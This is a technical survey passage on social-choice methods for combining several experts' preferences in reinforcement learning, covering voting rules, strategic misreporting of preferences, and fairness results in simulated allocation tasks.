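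For the three plans, the rule mixes C with a little B. If B has probability $b$, experts 1 and 2 have rank $0.6(1-b)^2$ and expert 3 has rank $1-0.5(1-b)^2$. These are equal when $(1-b)^2=10/11$, so the programme adopts B about 4.7% of the time and C 95.3%. Every expert prefers this lottery to 6/11 of all policies, which is more than the 4/9 guaranteed for three actions. Experts 1 and 2 score 0.57 and expert 3 scores 0.52, close to their scores under maximin, but doubling expert 3's reward no longer changes the result.

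An expert with unusually low scores also has less power under max-quantile than under maximin. With expert 4 on the panel, max-quantile chooses roughly 29% A, 29% B and 42% C, which gives experts 1 and 2 0.54 instead of the 0.09 they got under maximin. But the number of experts on each side still doesn't affect the result, so the policy is the same whether expert 3 has two opponents or 99.

### Approval and plurality

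Under α-approval, an expert approves every policy whose rank is at least $\alpha$, and the policy with the most approvals wins. Plurality is the case $\alpha=1$, where she approves only policies that are optimal for her. Many policies can tie, so Alamdari and colleagues suggest picking a Pareto optimal one, and in their simulations they pick the one with the highest total return. Applied to the three plans, this gives:

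| Rank needed for approval, $\alpha$ | Experts who approve | Policy | Experts 1 and 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 37% A, 63% C | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 11% A, 89% C | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 3 | C | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 6/11 | 3 | 4.7% B, 95.3% C | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Above 6/11 | 2 | A | 1 | 0 |

Expert 3 gains as the standard rises, until no policy can satisfy all three experts. The rule then leaves her with nothing. At $\alpha=0.9$, the tie-break causes this, because an even lottery between A and C also has two approvals and would give her 0.25.

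Counting the approvals for one policy is easy, but finding the policy with the most approvals can be very hard. To prove this for plurality, Alamdari and colleagues build a problem in which every state is a dispute between two experts and each action decides it for one of them. An expert approves a policy only if she wins all her disputes under it, so two experts who have a dispute cannot both approve the same policy. The experts who approve the best policy therefore form the largest possible group with no disputes among its members, and finding such a group is the maximum independent set problem from graph theory. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a fraction $1/n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ of the highest possible number of approvals, for any fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1.

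Finding the most approved policy remains NP-hard if the standard is lowered slightly, as long as $\alpha$ stays above 7/8. The proof encodes MAX-2SAT, an NP-hard problem that asks for true-or-false values satisfying as many "this or that" clauses as possible. Each state stands for a variable, and the probabilities of its two actions stand for true and false. Every clause has three experts, one for each way of making it true. An expert's return is the sum of the two matching action probabilities, which exceeds 3/2 for only one in eight random policies. She therefore approves a policy only if the sum is above 3/2, which requires both probabilities to exceed one half. Rounding them then gives values that satisfy her clause, so the most approved policy yields a solution to MAX-2SAT. For $\alpha$ up to $1/e$ the task is easy, given the volumes, because some policy has every expert's approval.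 The proofs do not cover the range between $1/e$ and 7/8.

These are worst cases, and mixed-integer programmes, which combine linear conditions with yes-or-no variables, often cope in practice. With returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the programme for α-approval is

$$\max\sum_i z_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i\,F_i^{-1}(\alpha)\le R_i\cdot d,\qquad d\in\mathcal O,\quad z_i\in\{0,1\}$$

Setting $z_i=1$ counts expert $i$'s approval and restricts the choice to policies that expert $i$ approves of. There is only one binary variable per expert, regardless of the number of states.

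### Borda

The Borda score of a policy is the sum of its ranks, $\sum_i F_i(J_i(\pi))$. Pooled comparisons also follow a Borda count, but that count includes only wins over the listed plans, while this one also includes wins over every lottery. Plan A scores 2, plan C scores 1.7 and plan B scores 1. Mixing C into A with probability $c$ lowers the score by $0.3c^2$, so the rule picks A and expert 3 gets nothing.

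Quantile fairness limits how far a policy can fall short on the Borda score. No policy can score more than $n$, and a $q$-quantile fair policy scores at least $qn$, so it achieves at least a fraction $q$ of the maximum. In the example, the max-quantile lottery does much better than this guarantee, scoring 18/11, or 82% of plan A's score.

Alamdari and colleagues suspect that finding the best Borda policy is NP-hard, but have not proved it. Their mixed-integer programme divides each expert's returns into steps of size $\varepsilon$ and adds the gain in rank for every step that a policy reaches. It rounds returns between two steps down to the lower one. They point out that this rounding does not guarantee a score within a factor $1-\varepsilon$ of the best, since a rank can rise steeply within a single step.

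The paper also gives a faster method, which relies on the distribution of returns having a single peak. Above the peak, the rank an expert gives a policy rises more and more slowly as the return increases. If the best policy lies above every expert's peak, ordinary convex optimisation can find it. Plan A, the best of the three plans, doesn't meet this condition. The peaks are at 0.6 for experts 1 and 2 and 0.5 for expert 3, and only plan C reaches all of them, so a search limited to returns at or above the peaks selects C instead of A. The paper's simulated warehouse inspections use this faster method, so the results may make Borda appear to treat minorities better than the exact rule does.

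Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on statements about six political topics. For each topic, a language model played 100 voters with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each and ranked all the statements from each voter's point of view. Each rule chose a winner using only 20 voters and 20 statements. Chooi and colleagues measured how large $\varepsilon$ must be before no coalition drawn from all 100 voters can block that winner, so lower is better. On abortion, the average $\varepsilon$ was 0.0008 for a rule designed to find the veto core, 0.0075 for Borda, 0.0609 for a statement picked at random and 0.0865 for plurality. Plurality did worse than random choice on all six topics, and Borda was the best of the standard rules.

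The measure naturally favours a rule built around the veto core. Borda does well on average but can still do badly in a particular case. On the three plans, for example, the measure is 0.07 for C and 0.33 for Borda's choice, A.

### Strength of preference

An expert's full ranking of randomised policies preserves how strong each of her preferences is relative to her others. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that if two rewards put all randomised policies in the same order, the returns under one are the returns under the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This weakens the common criticism that rankings ignore how much people care.

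Pooled comparisons of the three plans favoured A even when plan C was worth 0.9 to every expert. If the experts also ranked lotteries between A and B, C would win. Each expert would prefer C to most of these lotteries, so C's rank would be 0.9 for everyone and its Borda score would be 2.7, against 2 for A.

Ranks discard the relative scale of the experts' returns, as does rescaling everyone's returns to run from 0 to 1. Alamdari and colleagues consider this an advantage because behaviour does not reveal that scale. Max-quantile and Borda still compare experts, since they treat a rank of 0.6 as equally good for everyone. This is also a convention, though it is easier to explain than a multiplier.

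The rule can still account for strength of preference through the way it measures volume. Chooi and colleagues let the veto core use any probability distribution over the options in place of even volume. One choice weights each option in proportion to the total utility that voters get from it. A coalition then needs more members to veto an option that people value highly. To build this distribution, they first scale every voter's utilities to the same total, which again raises the question of how to put different voters' utilities on a common scale.

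Other research on coalitions uses the agents' returns directly. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested whether a group of agents could improve on a policy for generating text, in a small problem with three choices at each of four steps. No coalition could improve on the Nash-welfare policy at any level of polarisation, but the policy with the highest total return became easy to block.

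### The description of the options

Volume depends on what the analyst counts as a separate action. If the staff enter plan A twice, as morning calls and afternoon calls with identical results, the triangle becomes a solid with four corners, and a larger share of its volume lies near A. The night-call plan, which has a health gain of −1, would also take up volume.

| Options listed | Max-quantile policy | Experts 1 and 2 | Expert 3 | Borda policy |
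|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5% B, 95% C | 0.57 | 0.52 | A |
| A entered twice | 23% A, 77% C | 0.69 | 0.38 | A |
| Night calls added | 16% B, 84% C | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1% B, 99% C |

Entering A twice makes expert 3 seem easier to satisfy, because she now ranks C above 75% of policies instead of 50%. Adding the night-call plan moves Borda's choice almost all the way from A to C. So adding options can change the result of a rule based on volume, even though rescaling the rewards cannot.

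Chooi and colleagues reply that every voting rule needs some weighting of the options. A rule that treats all options alike gives them equal weight, even if no one chose that weighting. They would rather choose the weighting explicitly and find a distribution that the voters accept.

If the rewards depend on a few agreed features, the programme could also measure volume among the achievable feature expectations. Duplicate actions don't affect this volume, so entering A twice would not change the max-quantile policy. Grünbaum's inequality still applies, and with two features it guarantees everyone a rank of 4/9, regardless of the number of states. But the night-call plan would still distort the result, and so would adding a feature that nobody cares about.

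### Large problems

Computing exact volumes is impractical in many dimensions, but polynomial-time methods can approximate them. A simpler approach, which Jain and colleagues note for quantile shares, is to estimate an option's rank by drawing random options and counting how many the expert likes less. With 10,000 independent draws, the standard error of a rank is at most 0.005, whatever the number of states. Alamdari and colleagues drew 500,000 policies for a problem with 243 states, six actions and ten experts. This took under two hours per problem with 20 parallel processes, and each voting rule then ran in less than ten minutes. They say that going beyond thousands of states, actions or experts will require better algorithms.

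A more basic difficulty is that random policies earn similar returns in large problems. Suppose there are 100 states, each equally likely at every step whatever the programme does, and an expert wants one of two actions in each. Her return from a random policy averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.03. At $\alpha=0.9$ she would approve a policy that earns 0.54, although the maximum is 1. A policy that earns 0.6 beats 99.97% of the others, so a few thousand samples are too few to distinguish 0.6 from 1. Alamdari and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the sampled returns, so the ranks of the best policies depend partly on the curve's shape.

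When returns are normally distributed, equal ranks correspond to equal numbers of standard deviations above the average return of a random policy. Max-quantile is then the same as maximin with each expert's returns measured in standard deviations above that average.

Chooi and colleagues avoid computing volumes for the veto core by sampling a set of options, then repeatedly picking a voter at random and removing her least favourite until one option remains. The number of samples grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and does not depend on the number of voters. They prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 10,800 options. That is too many for a health official to judge herself, but a computer could answer for her using her learned reward.

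If policies were sampled uniformly from the polytope, the 100-state expert would almost certainly get less than two-thirds of her best return, because none of the sampled policies would be much better for her. The result would still satisfy the definition of the core, because the policies that everyone prefers to it could fill less than a tenth of the volume. Chooi and colleagues sample sensible statements from a language model. A health programme would need a similar source of sensible policies, and the experts would have to accept that source before they knew which plan it favoured.

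## Experts who misstate their preferences to change the result

The rules described so far treat each expert's behaviour as sincere. But an expert who knows that a system will combine her data with other people's may get a better result by acting on aims she does not have. Suppose the system rescales each expert's returns to run from 0 to 1 and adds them. Expert 3 can act on her true weights or as though they were $(1,1)$, by preferring C to both other plans and showing no preference between A and B.

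| Weights expert 3 acts on | Total, A | Total, B | Total, C | Winner | Her true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), her own | 2 | 1 | 1.7 | A | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2.2 | C | 0.5 |

She lies by withdrawing her support from plan B, which could not have won, and putting all her influence behind her second choice. Experts 1 and 2 each lose 0.4 as a result.

Under other rules, experts can gain from different lies. Under maximin, expert 3 gains by looking less satisfied than she is. If she acts as though she disliked health gain as much as she likes coverage, her rescaled score for C drops from 0.5 to 0.45. The rule then raises the probability of B from 1/11 to 3/23, and her true score rises from 0.545 to 0.565. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that experts can gain from lies of this kind under both MaxMin-RLHF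 and Zhong and colleagues' method for maximising the sum.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that pooled comparisons follow the Borda count, which gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If expert 3 reverses one answer and says she prefers C to B, C ties with A at four wins each. The review suggests majority-based rules as an alternative that is harder to manipulate. Under Copeland's rule, expert 3 cannot change the winner, because A beats each of the other plans by at least two to one whatever she says.

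### The multi-principal assistance game

In an assistance game, a robot acts for one human without knowing at first exactly what she wants. The two share a goal, so the human benefits from teaching the robot well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to several humans with different rewards. In the version closest to IRL, each human knows her own reward and begins by demonstrating behaviour in the same environment. The robot sees the demonstrations but never the rewards, then adopts a policy meant to maximise a welfare function of everyone's rewards, such as the sum or the minimum. One way is to infer each reward separately, combine the inferred rewards with the welfare function, and plan for the result.

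Human $h$ cares about both stages:

$$U_h=\alpha\,V_h(\text{her demonstrations})+(1-\alpha)\,V_h(\text{the robot's policy})$$

The weight $\alpha$ is larger when a human gives many demonstrations and smaller when the robot then acts many times. The robot's policy depends on everyone's demonstrations, so the best demonstration for one human to give may depend on what the others show. Fickinger and colleagues call a procedure straightforward if every human has a strategy that is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other humans do.

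### Gibbard's theorem

In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if people may have any preferences, a straightforward procedure that involves no chance either allows only two outcomes or lets one person dictate the result. In 1978 he extended the theorem to procedures that use chance. Under some technical conditions, a straightforward procedure of this kind must be a lottery over procedures that each either restrict the outcome to two options or let one person choose from a fixed menu of lotteries.

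The theorem applies to demonstrations because they work like ballots. With finitely many states, actions and steps, there are finitely many trajectories, and the robot's method maps the demonstrated trajectories to one trajectory or a lottery over several. Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem when $\alpha$ is small enough that the humans care almost entirely about what the robot does after the demonstrations.

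If one expert is drawn at random and her favourite plan is adopted, no expert can gain by misstating her preferences. For the three plans, this method gives the same lottery as pooling the demonstrations, a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of B. But there are mixtures of A and C that every expert prefers to this lottery.

Kleine Buening and colleagues call a method strategyproof if no expert ever gains by misreporting. They prove that with $k$ experts, any such method can achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best total return. The worst case resembles plan C. Each expert has a favourite worth 1 to her and almost nothing to anyone else, and everyone's second choice is the same compromise, worth 0.99 to each. The compromise therefore has a total return of $0.99k$, compared with about 1 for each favourite.

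### Misleading a maximum-entropy learner

Fickinger and colleagues tested whether a human could mislead a robot that pools demonstrations, fits a maximum-entropy reward and follows the best policy for it. They used a 5-by-6 grid with three features and 40 time steps. Two humans each gave one trajectory. The second, who had weights $(0.9,1,0)$, could choose hers strategically.

When the first human had weights $(1,0,0)$, the second did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first had weights $(0,0,1)$, so that the two had no interest in common, the solver found a trajectory that was better for the second than the honest one. Lying can therefore help the demonstrator, but we can infer little about how often from one grid and two opponents.

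The solver exploits the way maximum-entropy fitting matches average feature totals. If one human's demonstration pulls the average away from the second human's ideal, the second can overshoot in the other direction. A follow-up paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, gives the target for any number $N$ of humans:

$$N\mu_i^\star-\sum_{j\neq i}\varphi(\tau_j)$$

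where $\mu_i^\star$ holds the feature expectations of human $i$'s ideal policy. She demonstrates whatever comes closest to this target. Finding it is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, so the difficulty of the calculation is no protection.

This target is a heuristic, and bringing the average closer to her ideal does not always earn her more. If the robot reproduced the average behaviour, she could not gain by lying. Her return would be the average of her returns from all the demonstrations, and she controls only her own, so she should demonstrate the behaviour she values most. In the three-plan example, expert 3 gets 1/3 from the pooled lottery if she demonstrates B, and only 1/6 if she demonstrates C. She can gain by lying because the robot goes on to maximise the fitted reward instead of copying the average.

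### When a false demonstration has a cost

A demonstration can also be real work with real results. A driver who takes a bad route to mislead a navigation system arrives late. Fickinger and colleagues call a procedure "collegial" if the humans earn enough of their reward through their own actions. Let $\kappa$ be the weight a human puts on the results of her demonstration, relative to the results of the robot's behaviour. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, they state that every procedure is straightforward when

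$$\kappa>M$$

The reasoning is simplest for a single decision. A false demonstration reduces the human's own reward by at least 1, which is weighted by $\kappa$, and improves the robot's choice by at most $M$, so lying does not help when $\kappa>M$. If rewards need not be whole numbers, the condition becomes $\kappa>M/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between a human's best reward and any lower one. Expert 3 has $M=1$ and $\Delta=0.5$, so the bound is 2. Her particular lie loses her $0.5\kappa$ and gains her 0.5, so it leaves her worse off once $\kappa$ exceeds 1.

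The condition seems too weak for longer tasks, because $M$ limits the reward for only one step, and over $T$ steps a lie could improve the robot's behaviour by as much as $TM$. For whole-number rewards, $\kappa>TM$ would be a safer requirement. A human with two equally good demonstrations could still choose between them strategically, although both would be honest.

The earlier paper has a version for repeated choices. Each human acts $n$ times, and the robot then acts once, taking the action that most humans chose most often. To disguise her favourite, a human must avoid it in at least half her turns, and each time she loses at least $\Delta$. If her favourite is worth $R^*$, honesty is therefore best when

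$$n>\frac{2R^*}{\Delta}$$

For expert 3 the bound is 4, so five turns are enough. But if the programme then follows the chosen plan for 52 weeks, the possible gain is 52 times as large, and by the same argument she would need more than 208 turns.

Smaller penalties for lying still reduce how often it helps. Suppose three voters choose among three options by plurality, and each voter's values for the options add up to 1. A lie can help a voter only if the other two split their votes between her second and third choices. An honest vote then leads to a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice makes it win. Lying is therefore better for her if she values her second choice at more than 1/3, which is true for a third of all possible sets of values. If she also receives the value of the option she votes for once, whichever option wins, that share falls to a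 ninth.

In a grid test, Fickinger and colleagues found that the strategic human became honest when the weight on her own demonstration exceeded 100, and the total return from the robot's behaviour then rose significantly. Their solver trades off her return against a squared distance between feature totals, so the weight does not directly measure how much she has at stake in one stage relative to the other.

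Even honest demonstrations show only the experts' favourites, so they can miss a compromise such as plan C. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that the robot block any choice a human has already made, so that she works down her list from best to worst. An option chosen in round $t$ earns $1/t$ points, and the robot draws its final action with probability proportional to points. The robot also has a 50% chance overall of stopping early and picking at random. With $m$ options, the best possible total is at most of order $\sqrt{m\log m}$ times the expected total. For the three plans, the robot picks A 38% of the time, B 32% and C 30%. Some lottery between A and C would again be better for every expert.

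### Experts who decide for other people

These bounds assume that the demonstrator receives the payoff, but a health official's call list mainly affects her patients. If she cares about them, she still loses something by her own standard when she demonstrates falsely, but $\kappa$ then depends on how many patients each stage affects. Suppose she demonstrates on 100 patients, and the programme then applies the chosen plan to 10,000 for the same length of time. If she values every patient equally, $\kappa$ is 0.01, far below the 1 needed to keep expert 3 honest. The more she cares about patients elsewhere, the stronger her reason to mislead the system. A professional duty to the patients in the demonstration may restrain her more than this loss does.

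An official who cares mostly about her own workload bears only part of the harm from a bad call list, which falls first on the patients. Hypothetical comparisons offer no protection, because someone loses nothing by misreporting which of two summaries she prefers. In that case $\kappa$ is zero.

Employers can also deter misstatement with penalties. Fickinger and colleagues discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was repeating racist remarks within a day. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender. But an employer who penalises unusual behaviour also penalises honest dissent. Expert 3, who sincerely prefers plan B, might be questioned for demonstrating it but not for demonstrating plan A.

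Old records are safer from strategic distortion because a nurse who made her decisions before anyone planned to learn from them had no reason to distort them to influence the learned reward, though she may have had other reasons to distort them.

### Medians, payments and separate votes

More recent work looks for ways to protect against misstated preferences when demonstrations or answers cost nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues first show how much damage one expert can do when a system adds unscaled rewards. The expert claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody but accompanies her preferred option. In the worst case, this reduces the total return from nearly the maximum to almost zero. Rescaling everyone's returns defeats this attack in a panel of three or more, but expert 3's lie worked even with rescaled returns.

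One remedy is to fit each person's weights separately and take the median of each weight. Someone whose weight is already above the median cannot raise the median by exaggerating. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per person, the possible gain from lying is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided the comparisons cover the possible policies well.

The guarantee also requires that the system can set each feature independently, but the three plans trade health gain against coverage. Suppose a newcomer with weights $(2,1.4)$ joins experts 1 and 3. Her favourite is A, but the median weights are $(1,1)$, which select C. If she halves her reported weights to $(1,0.7)$, they become the median and A wins. The proof that the method approaches the best total also assumes that the median and the average converge, which may not happen in a lopsided population. If two-thirds of people give coverage a weight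 of 0 and the rest give it 1, the median stays at 0 and the average at 1/3.

Payments can remove the incentive to lie more directly. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) learns each person's costs from comparisons. It then applies the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, which charges people for the loss their reports impose on others. If one point of score were worth one unit of money to each expert, expert 3's lie would reduce the others' total from 2 to 1.2, so she would owe 0.8 for a gain of 0.5. In a simulated electricity market with 1,000 comparisons per household, the largest gain from misreporting was 0.03, compared with 0.22 when the operator paid households the costs they reported.

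Landolt and colleagues assume that they know how consistently each person answers, because otherwise the payments would be on the wrong scale. They acknowledge that the payments may not balance, so the planner could lose money. In a health programme, the charge would fall on whoever represented the high-risk patients.

If the right answer eventually becomes known, a system can reward accurate reports with more influence instead of money. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, do this for reports such as whether a road is congested, which road sensors later confirm, and prove that workers then report truthfully. A health programme could check predictions about which patients will answer the phone, but no later observation will show how much weight coverage should get. For subjective judgements, *A Survey of Reinforcement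 Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older payment schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that can elicit honest reports even when the reports can't be checked immediately.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that make many two-way choices, such as which of two patients to phone. It assumes that every expert's reward is linear in known features. This allows a narrower range of preferences than Gibbard did, so more strategyproof rules exist. One is to hold a separate vote on each choice and follow either the majority or a randomly drawn expert. An expert's vote on one pair of patients affects only that pair, so she has no reason to vote against her own view.

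Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that pooled comparisons can be strategyproof, provided that the experts answer without error and the system gets the same mix of questions as in training and chooses at random with the fitted probabilities. This doesn't contradict expert 3's gain from reversing an answer, because that gain required the programme to adopt the plan with the highest fitted reward. Similarly, lying in demonstrations could benefit an expert only if the robot maximised the fitted reward.

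Choosing at random protects honesty but can lose almost all of the achievable return, at worst when one person cares strongly about something and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, including some about kidneys and donated food. In the kidney and food choices, people mostly agreed on which considerations counted in favour of a recipient but differed over how much they mattered.

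## Fairness and performance in simulated allocation tasks

The three-plan example involves only one decision. Alamdari and colleagues tested their voting rules on a larger problem, modeled on food inspection and pest control, in which one inspector looks after five warehouses and the experts disagree about which warehouses matter.

### One inspector, five warehouses

Each of the five warehouses is normal, at risk or in an incident, which gives $3^5=243$ states. At every step the inspector either visits one warehouse, which returns it to normal, or does nothing. An unvisited warehouse moves from normal to at risk, and from at risk to an incident, with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.8 per step. A normal warehouse left unvisited therefore reaches an incident in 2.5 to 4 steps on average, while a strict rotation visits each warehouse only every fifth step.

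Expert $i$ has a list $\ell_i$ of the warehouses she cares about, and her reward at each step is

$$r_i=-\mathbb 1[\text{a visit takes place}]-\sum_{j\in\ell_i}\rho_i\,w_j\,\mathbb 1[\text{incident at } j \text{ and no visit there}]$$

Each warehouse has a penalty $w_j$ between 100 and 250, which is the same for all experts. Each expert has a multiplier $\rho_i$, which the simulation draws at random between 0.25 and the number of experts. One expert's penalties can therefore be up to 20 times as large as another's in a panel of five, and up to 40 times in a panel of ten. The experts' behaviour would reveal very little about $\rho_i$, because even the smallest penalty after scaling, 25, is much larger than the cost of a visit.

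Alamdari and colleagues ran six rules on ten random instances of each of two scenarios. In the first, five experts each care about a different warehouse. In the second, ten experts each care about a random subset of warehouses. Two of the rules, the sum and maximin (in its leximin form), used the rewards on their original, unequal scales. The other four, which don't depend on an expert's scale, were max-quantile, Borda, and approval with the required rank set at 0.8 and at 0.9.

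To score the resulting policies, they rescaled each expert's returns to run from 0 to 1. They then computed Nash welfare, here the geometric mean of the rescaled returns, and the Gini index:

$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|V_i-V_j|}{2n\sum_i V_i}$$

The Gini index is half the average gap between two experts' returns, divided by the average return. It measures unevenness, unlike the generalised Gini function, which a planner maximises. The index is 0 when all experts have equal returns. If one of five experts gets nothing and the others have equal returns, it is 0.2, and if two get nothing, it is 0.4.

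| Rule | Gini, 5 experts | Nash welfare, 5 experts | Gini, 10 experts | Nash welfare, 10 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.439 ± 0.009 | 0.050 ± 0.017 | 0.202 ± 0.018 | 0.574 ± 0.047 |
| Maximin | 0.286 ± 0.030 | 0.221 ± 0.072 | 0.213 ± 0.021 | 0.466 ± 0.058 |
| Approval, 0.8 | 0.123 ± 0.005 | 0.519 ± 0.005 | 0.135 ± 0.004 | 0.674 ± 0.020 |
| Approval, 0.9 | 0.079 ± 0.006 | 0.529 ± 0.005 | 0.126 ± 0.003 | 0.675 ± 0.021 |
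| Borda | 0.023 ± 0.002 | 0.536 ± 0.006 | 0.103 ± 0.008 | 0.680 ± 0.026 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 ± 0.002 | 0.536 ± 0.006 | 0.063 ± 0.007 | 0.647 ± 0.023 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. With five experts, max-quantile gives each one almost the same result, about 54% of the way from her worst policy to her best. The sum's Gini index is 0.44, which is slightly more unequal than if two experts got nothing and the other three got equal amounts. Alamdari and colleagues also mention plurality, which satisfied one expert perfectly and ignored almost all the others.

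With ten experts, max-quantile is clearly more even than Borda, since the difference in the Gini index is nearly four times its standard error if the errors are independent. Borda's lead in Nash welfare is smaller than its standard error, so the data don't show which of the two is better on that measure. Borda's results come from the faster method of finding its winner, which may make the rule look better than it is.

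### How much of the gap is due to scale

Although maximin is designed to protect the worst-off expert, it performed poorly because it protected whoever had the lowest raw return. In the three-plan example, a larger scale reduced an expert's influence. Here the rewards are penalties, so a larger scale makes an expert look worse off, and maximin favours her, as the sum does.

We can check the size of this effect on the three plans by recording each score as a shortfall from 1, which turns the experts' returns into penalties too. On equal scales, maximin still gives every expert 6/11, and the Gini index is 0. If expert 3's penalties double, maximin adopts B with probability 3/8 and C otherwise. Experts 1 and 2 then score 0.38, expert 3 scores 0.69, and the index rises to 0.14. If her penalties are 20 times as large, the index rises to 0.56. Differences in scale alone could therefore account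 for all of maximin's unevenness in the warehouses.

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports the obvious comparison, which is with the sum and maximin on rescaled returns. It would have required little extra work, because scoring the policies already required each expert's best and worst return. Even without running it, we know that maximin on rescaled returns would give the worst-off expert the highest score that any policy can, and that a rule that maximises Nash welfare would do at least as well as max-quantile on that measure. The rescaled sum would have the highest average, but it could still neglect an expert, as it does when it chooses plan A.

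The experiment is good evidence that adding up rewards of unknown scale, or comparing their minimum, treats experts badly, but weak evidence that ranks are better than rescaling. Someone choosing between ranks and rescaling would learn more from how each method's results change when the list of options changes.

### Experts and warehouses

Both measures in the table concern fairness between experts. In the five-expert scenario, this is close to fairness between warehouses, because each warehouse has its own expert. But rescaling removes $w_j$ along with $\rho_i$, so an incident with a penalty of 250 counts no more than one with a penalty of 100. If the penalties reflect real damage, such as the number of people who would eat contaminated food, the even policy sends the inspector to the wrong places too often.

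With ten experts, each expert's penalties keep their relative sizes within her own list. How much protection a warehouse gets now depends on how many lists it appears on, and a warehouse on no list gets none. The paper doesn't report incident rates by warehouse, so we can't tell from its results whether a policy that treated the experts evenly also treated the warehouses evenly.

### A teacher who prefers even outcomes

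Fairness between recipients can also enter through the comparisons themselves, if the person answering cares about it. Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2023), in *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for this case. It learns a vector of rewards, $\hat r$, with one component for each user or objective. The Bradley–Terry formula then compares two trajectories by

$$\hat R(\tau)=W_{\text{Gini}}\Big(\sum_t\gamma^{t}\,\hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

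so the model assumes that the teacher adds up what each user receives and judges the totals by the generalised Gini function. The policy maximises the same function.

An ordinary single reward could not represent such a teacher. Suppose she judges two-week clips of the calling programme and gives the less satisfied objective a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 1/2. Using plan A twice produces totals of 2 and 0, which she values at 1, and she values using plan B twice the same. Using each plan once produces totals of 1 and 1, which she values at 1.5. For a single reward to match these preferences, $r(A)+r(B)$ would have to exceed both $2r(A)$ and $2r(B)$, which is impossible.

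The main test was a conservation problem with two endangered species, sea otters and the northern abalone they eat. A manager can introduce otters, control their numbers, act against poachers, split effort between otter control and action against poachers, or do nothing. Introducing otters carelessly can drive the abalone to extinction. The baselines were PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from a given reward, and the usual method of learning one reward from comparisons. Over 100 trajectories, the new method had the highest welfare score, the most balanced population densities and the lowest coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

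The new method's lead on the welfare score is unsurprising because, unlike the baselines, it maximises that score. The population densities are better evidence. Siddique and colleagues also tested the method on a grid where an agent gathers gold, gems and less valuable stones. They report that the method was both efficient and fair across their experiments.

All the answers came from simulated teachers. The journal version, *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2026), adds teachers who are short-sighted, stray from their own preferences or give corrupted feedback, and concludes that the policies remain efficient and impartial. These teachers make mistakes, but they still want an even outcome, so the method can learn a concern for fairness from them. It doesn't create one from the disagreement between Experts 1, 2 and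 3, because each wants her own objective maximised and none of their answers would favour alternating between A and B for the sake of balance.

### A short list of policies instead of one

A programme may not have settled how much weight to give the worst-off. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, propose computing a small portfolio of policies that between them do well under a whole family of welfare functions. The family is the generalised $p$-mean,

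$$f(V,p)=\Big(\frac1n\sum_i V_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

for $p$ up to 1. It ranks policies as the α-fair family does with $\alpha=1-p$, so it runs from maximin at minus infinity through Nash welfare at 0 to the average at 1. A portfolio has quality $c$ if, for every $p$, at least one of its policies achieves a fraction $c$ of the best possible value.

The algorithm starts at the egalitarian end of the range of $p$. When $p$ is negative, the $p$-mean is at most $n^{1/|p|}$ times the lowest return. This factor equals $1/c$ at $p_0=-\ln n/\ln(1/c)$, so the best policy for $p_0$ achieves at least $c$ times the optimal $p$-mean for every lower $p$. For three experts and $c=0.9$, $p_0$ is about −10.4.

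The algorithm then looks for the largest $p$ up to which it can show the same policy is good enough, trains a new policy at that $p$, and repeats until it reaches $p=1$. It does not have to check every value in between, because a $p$-mean never falls as $p$ rises. A policy is good enough for the whole interval from $a$ to $b$ if its value at $p=a$ is at least $c$ times the best value at $p=b$.

The number of policies is at most of order $\ln\kappa/\ln(1/c)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. The number of experts does not appear in this bound. The rewards must all be positive, and the α-fair family's problems with units and zero points remain.

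In the three-plan example, plan C alone achieves at least 85% of the best value at every $p$, even compared with lotteries. It does worst under the plain average, where A is better. Adding A to the portfolio raises the guarantee to 91%.

Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on three tasks. In the first, a taxi serves four routes and can carry one passenger at a time. In the second, a relief agency divides supplies among 12 groups of neighbourhoods that differ in income, density and distance from infrastructure. In the third, a health programme in India decides which mothers to phone, with rewards that favour different social groups. The baselines were portfolios of the same size, containing either random policies or the best policies for random values of $p$.

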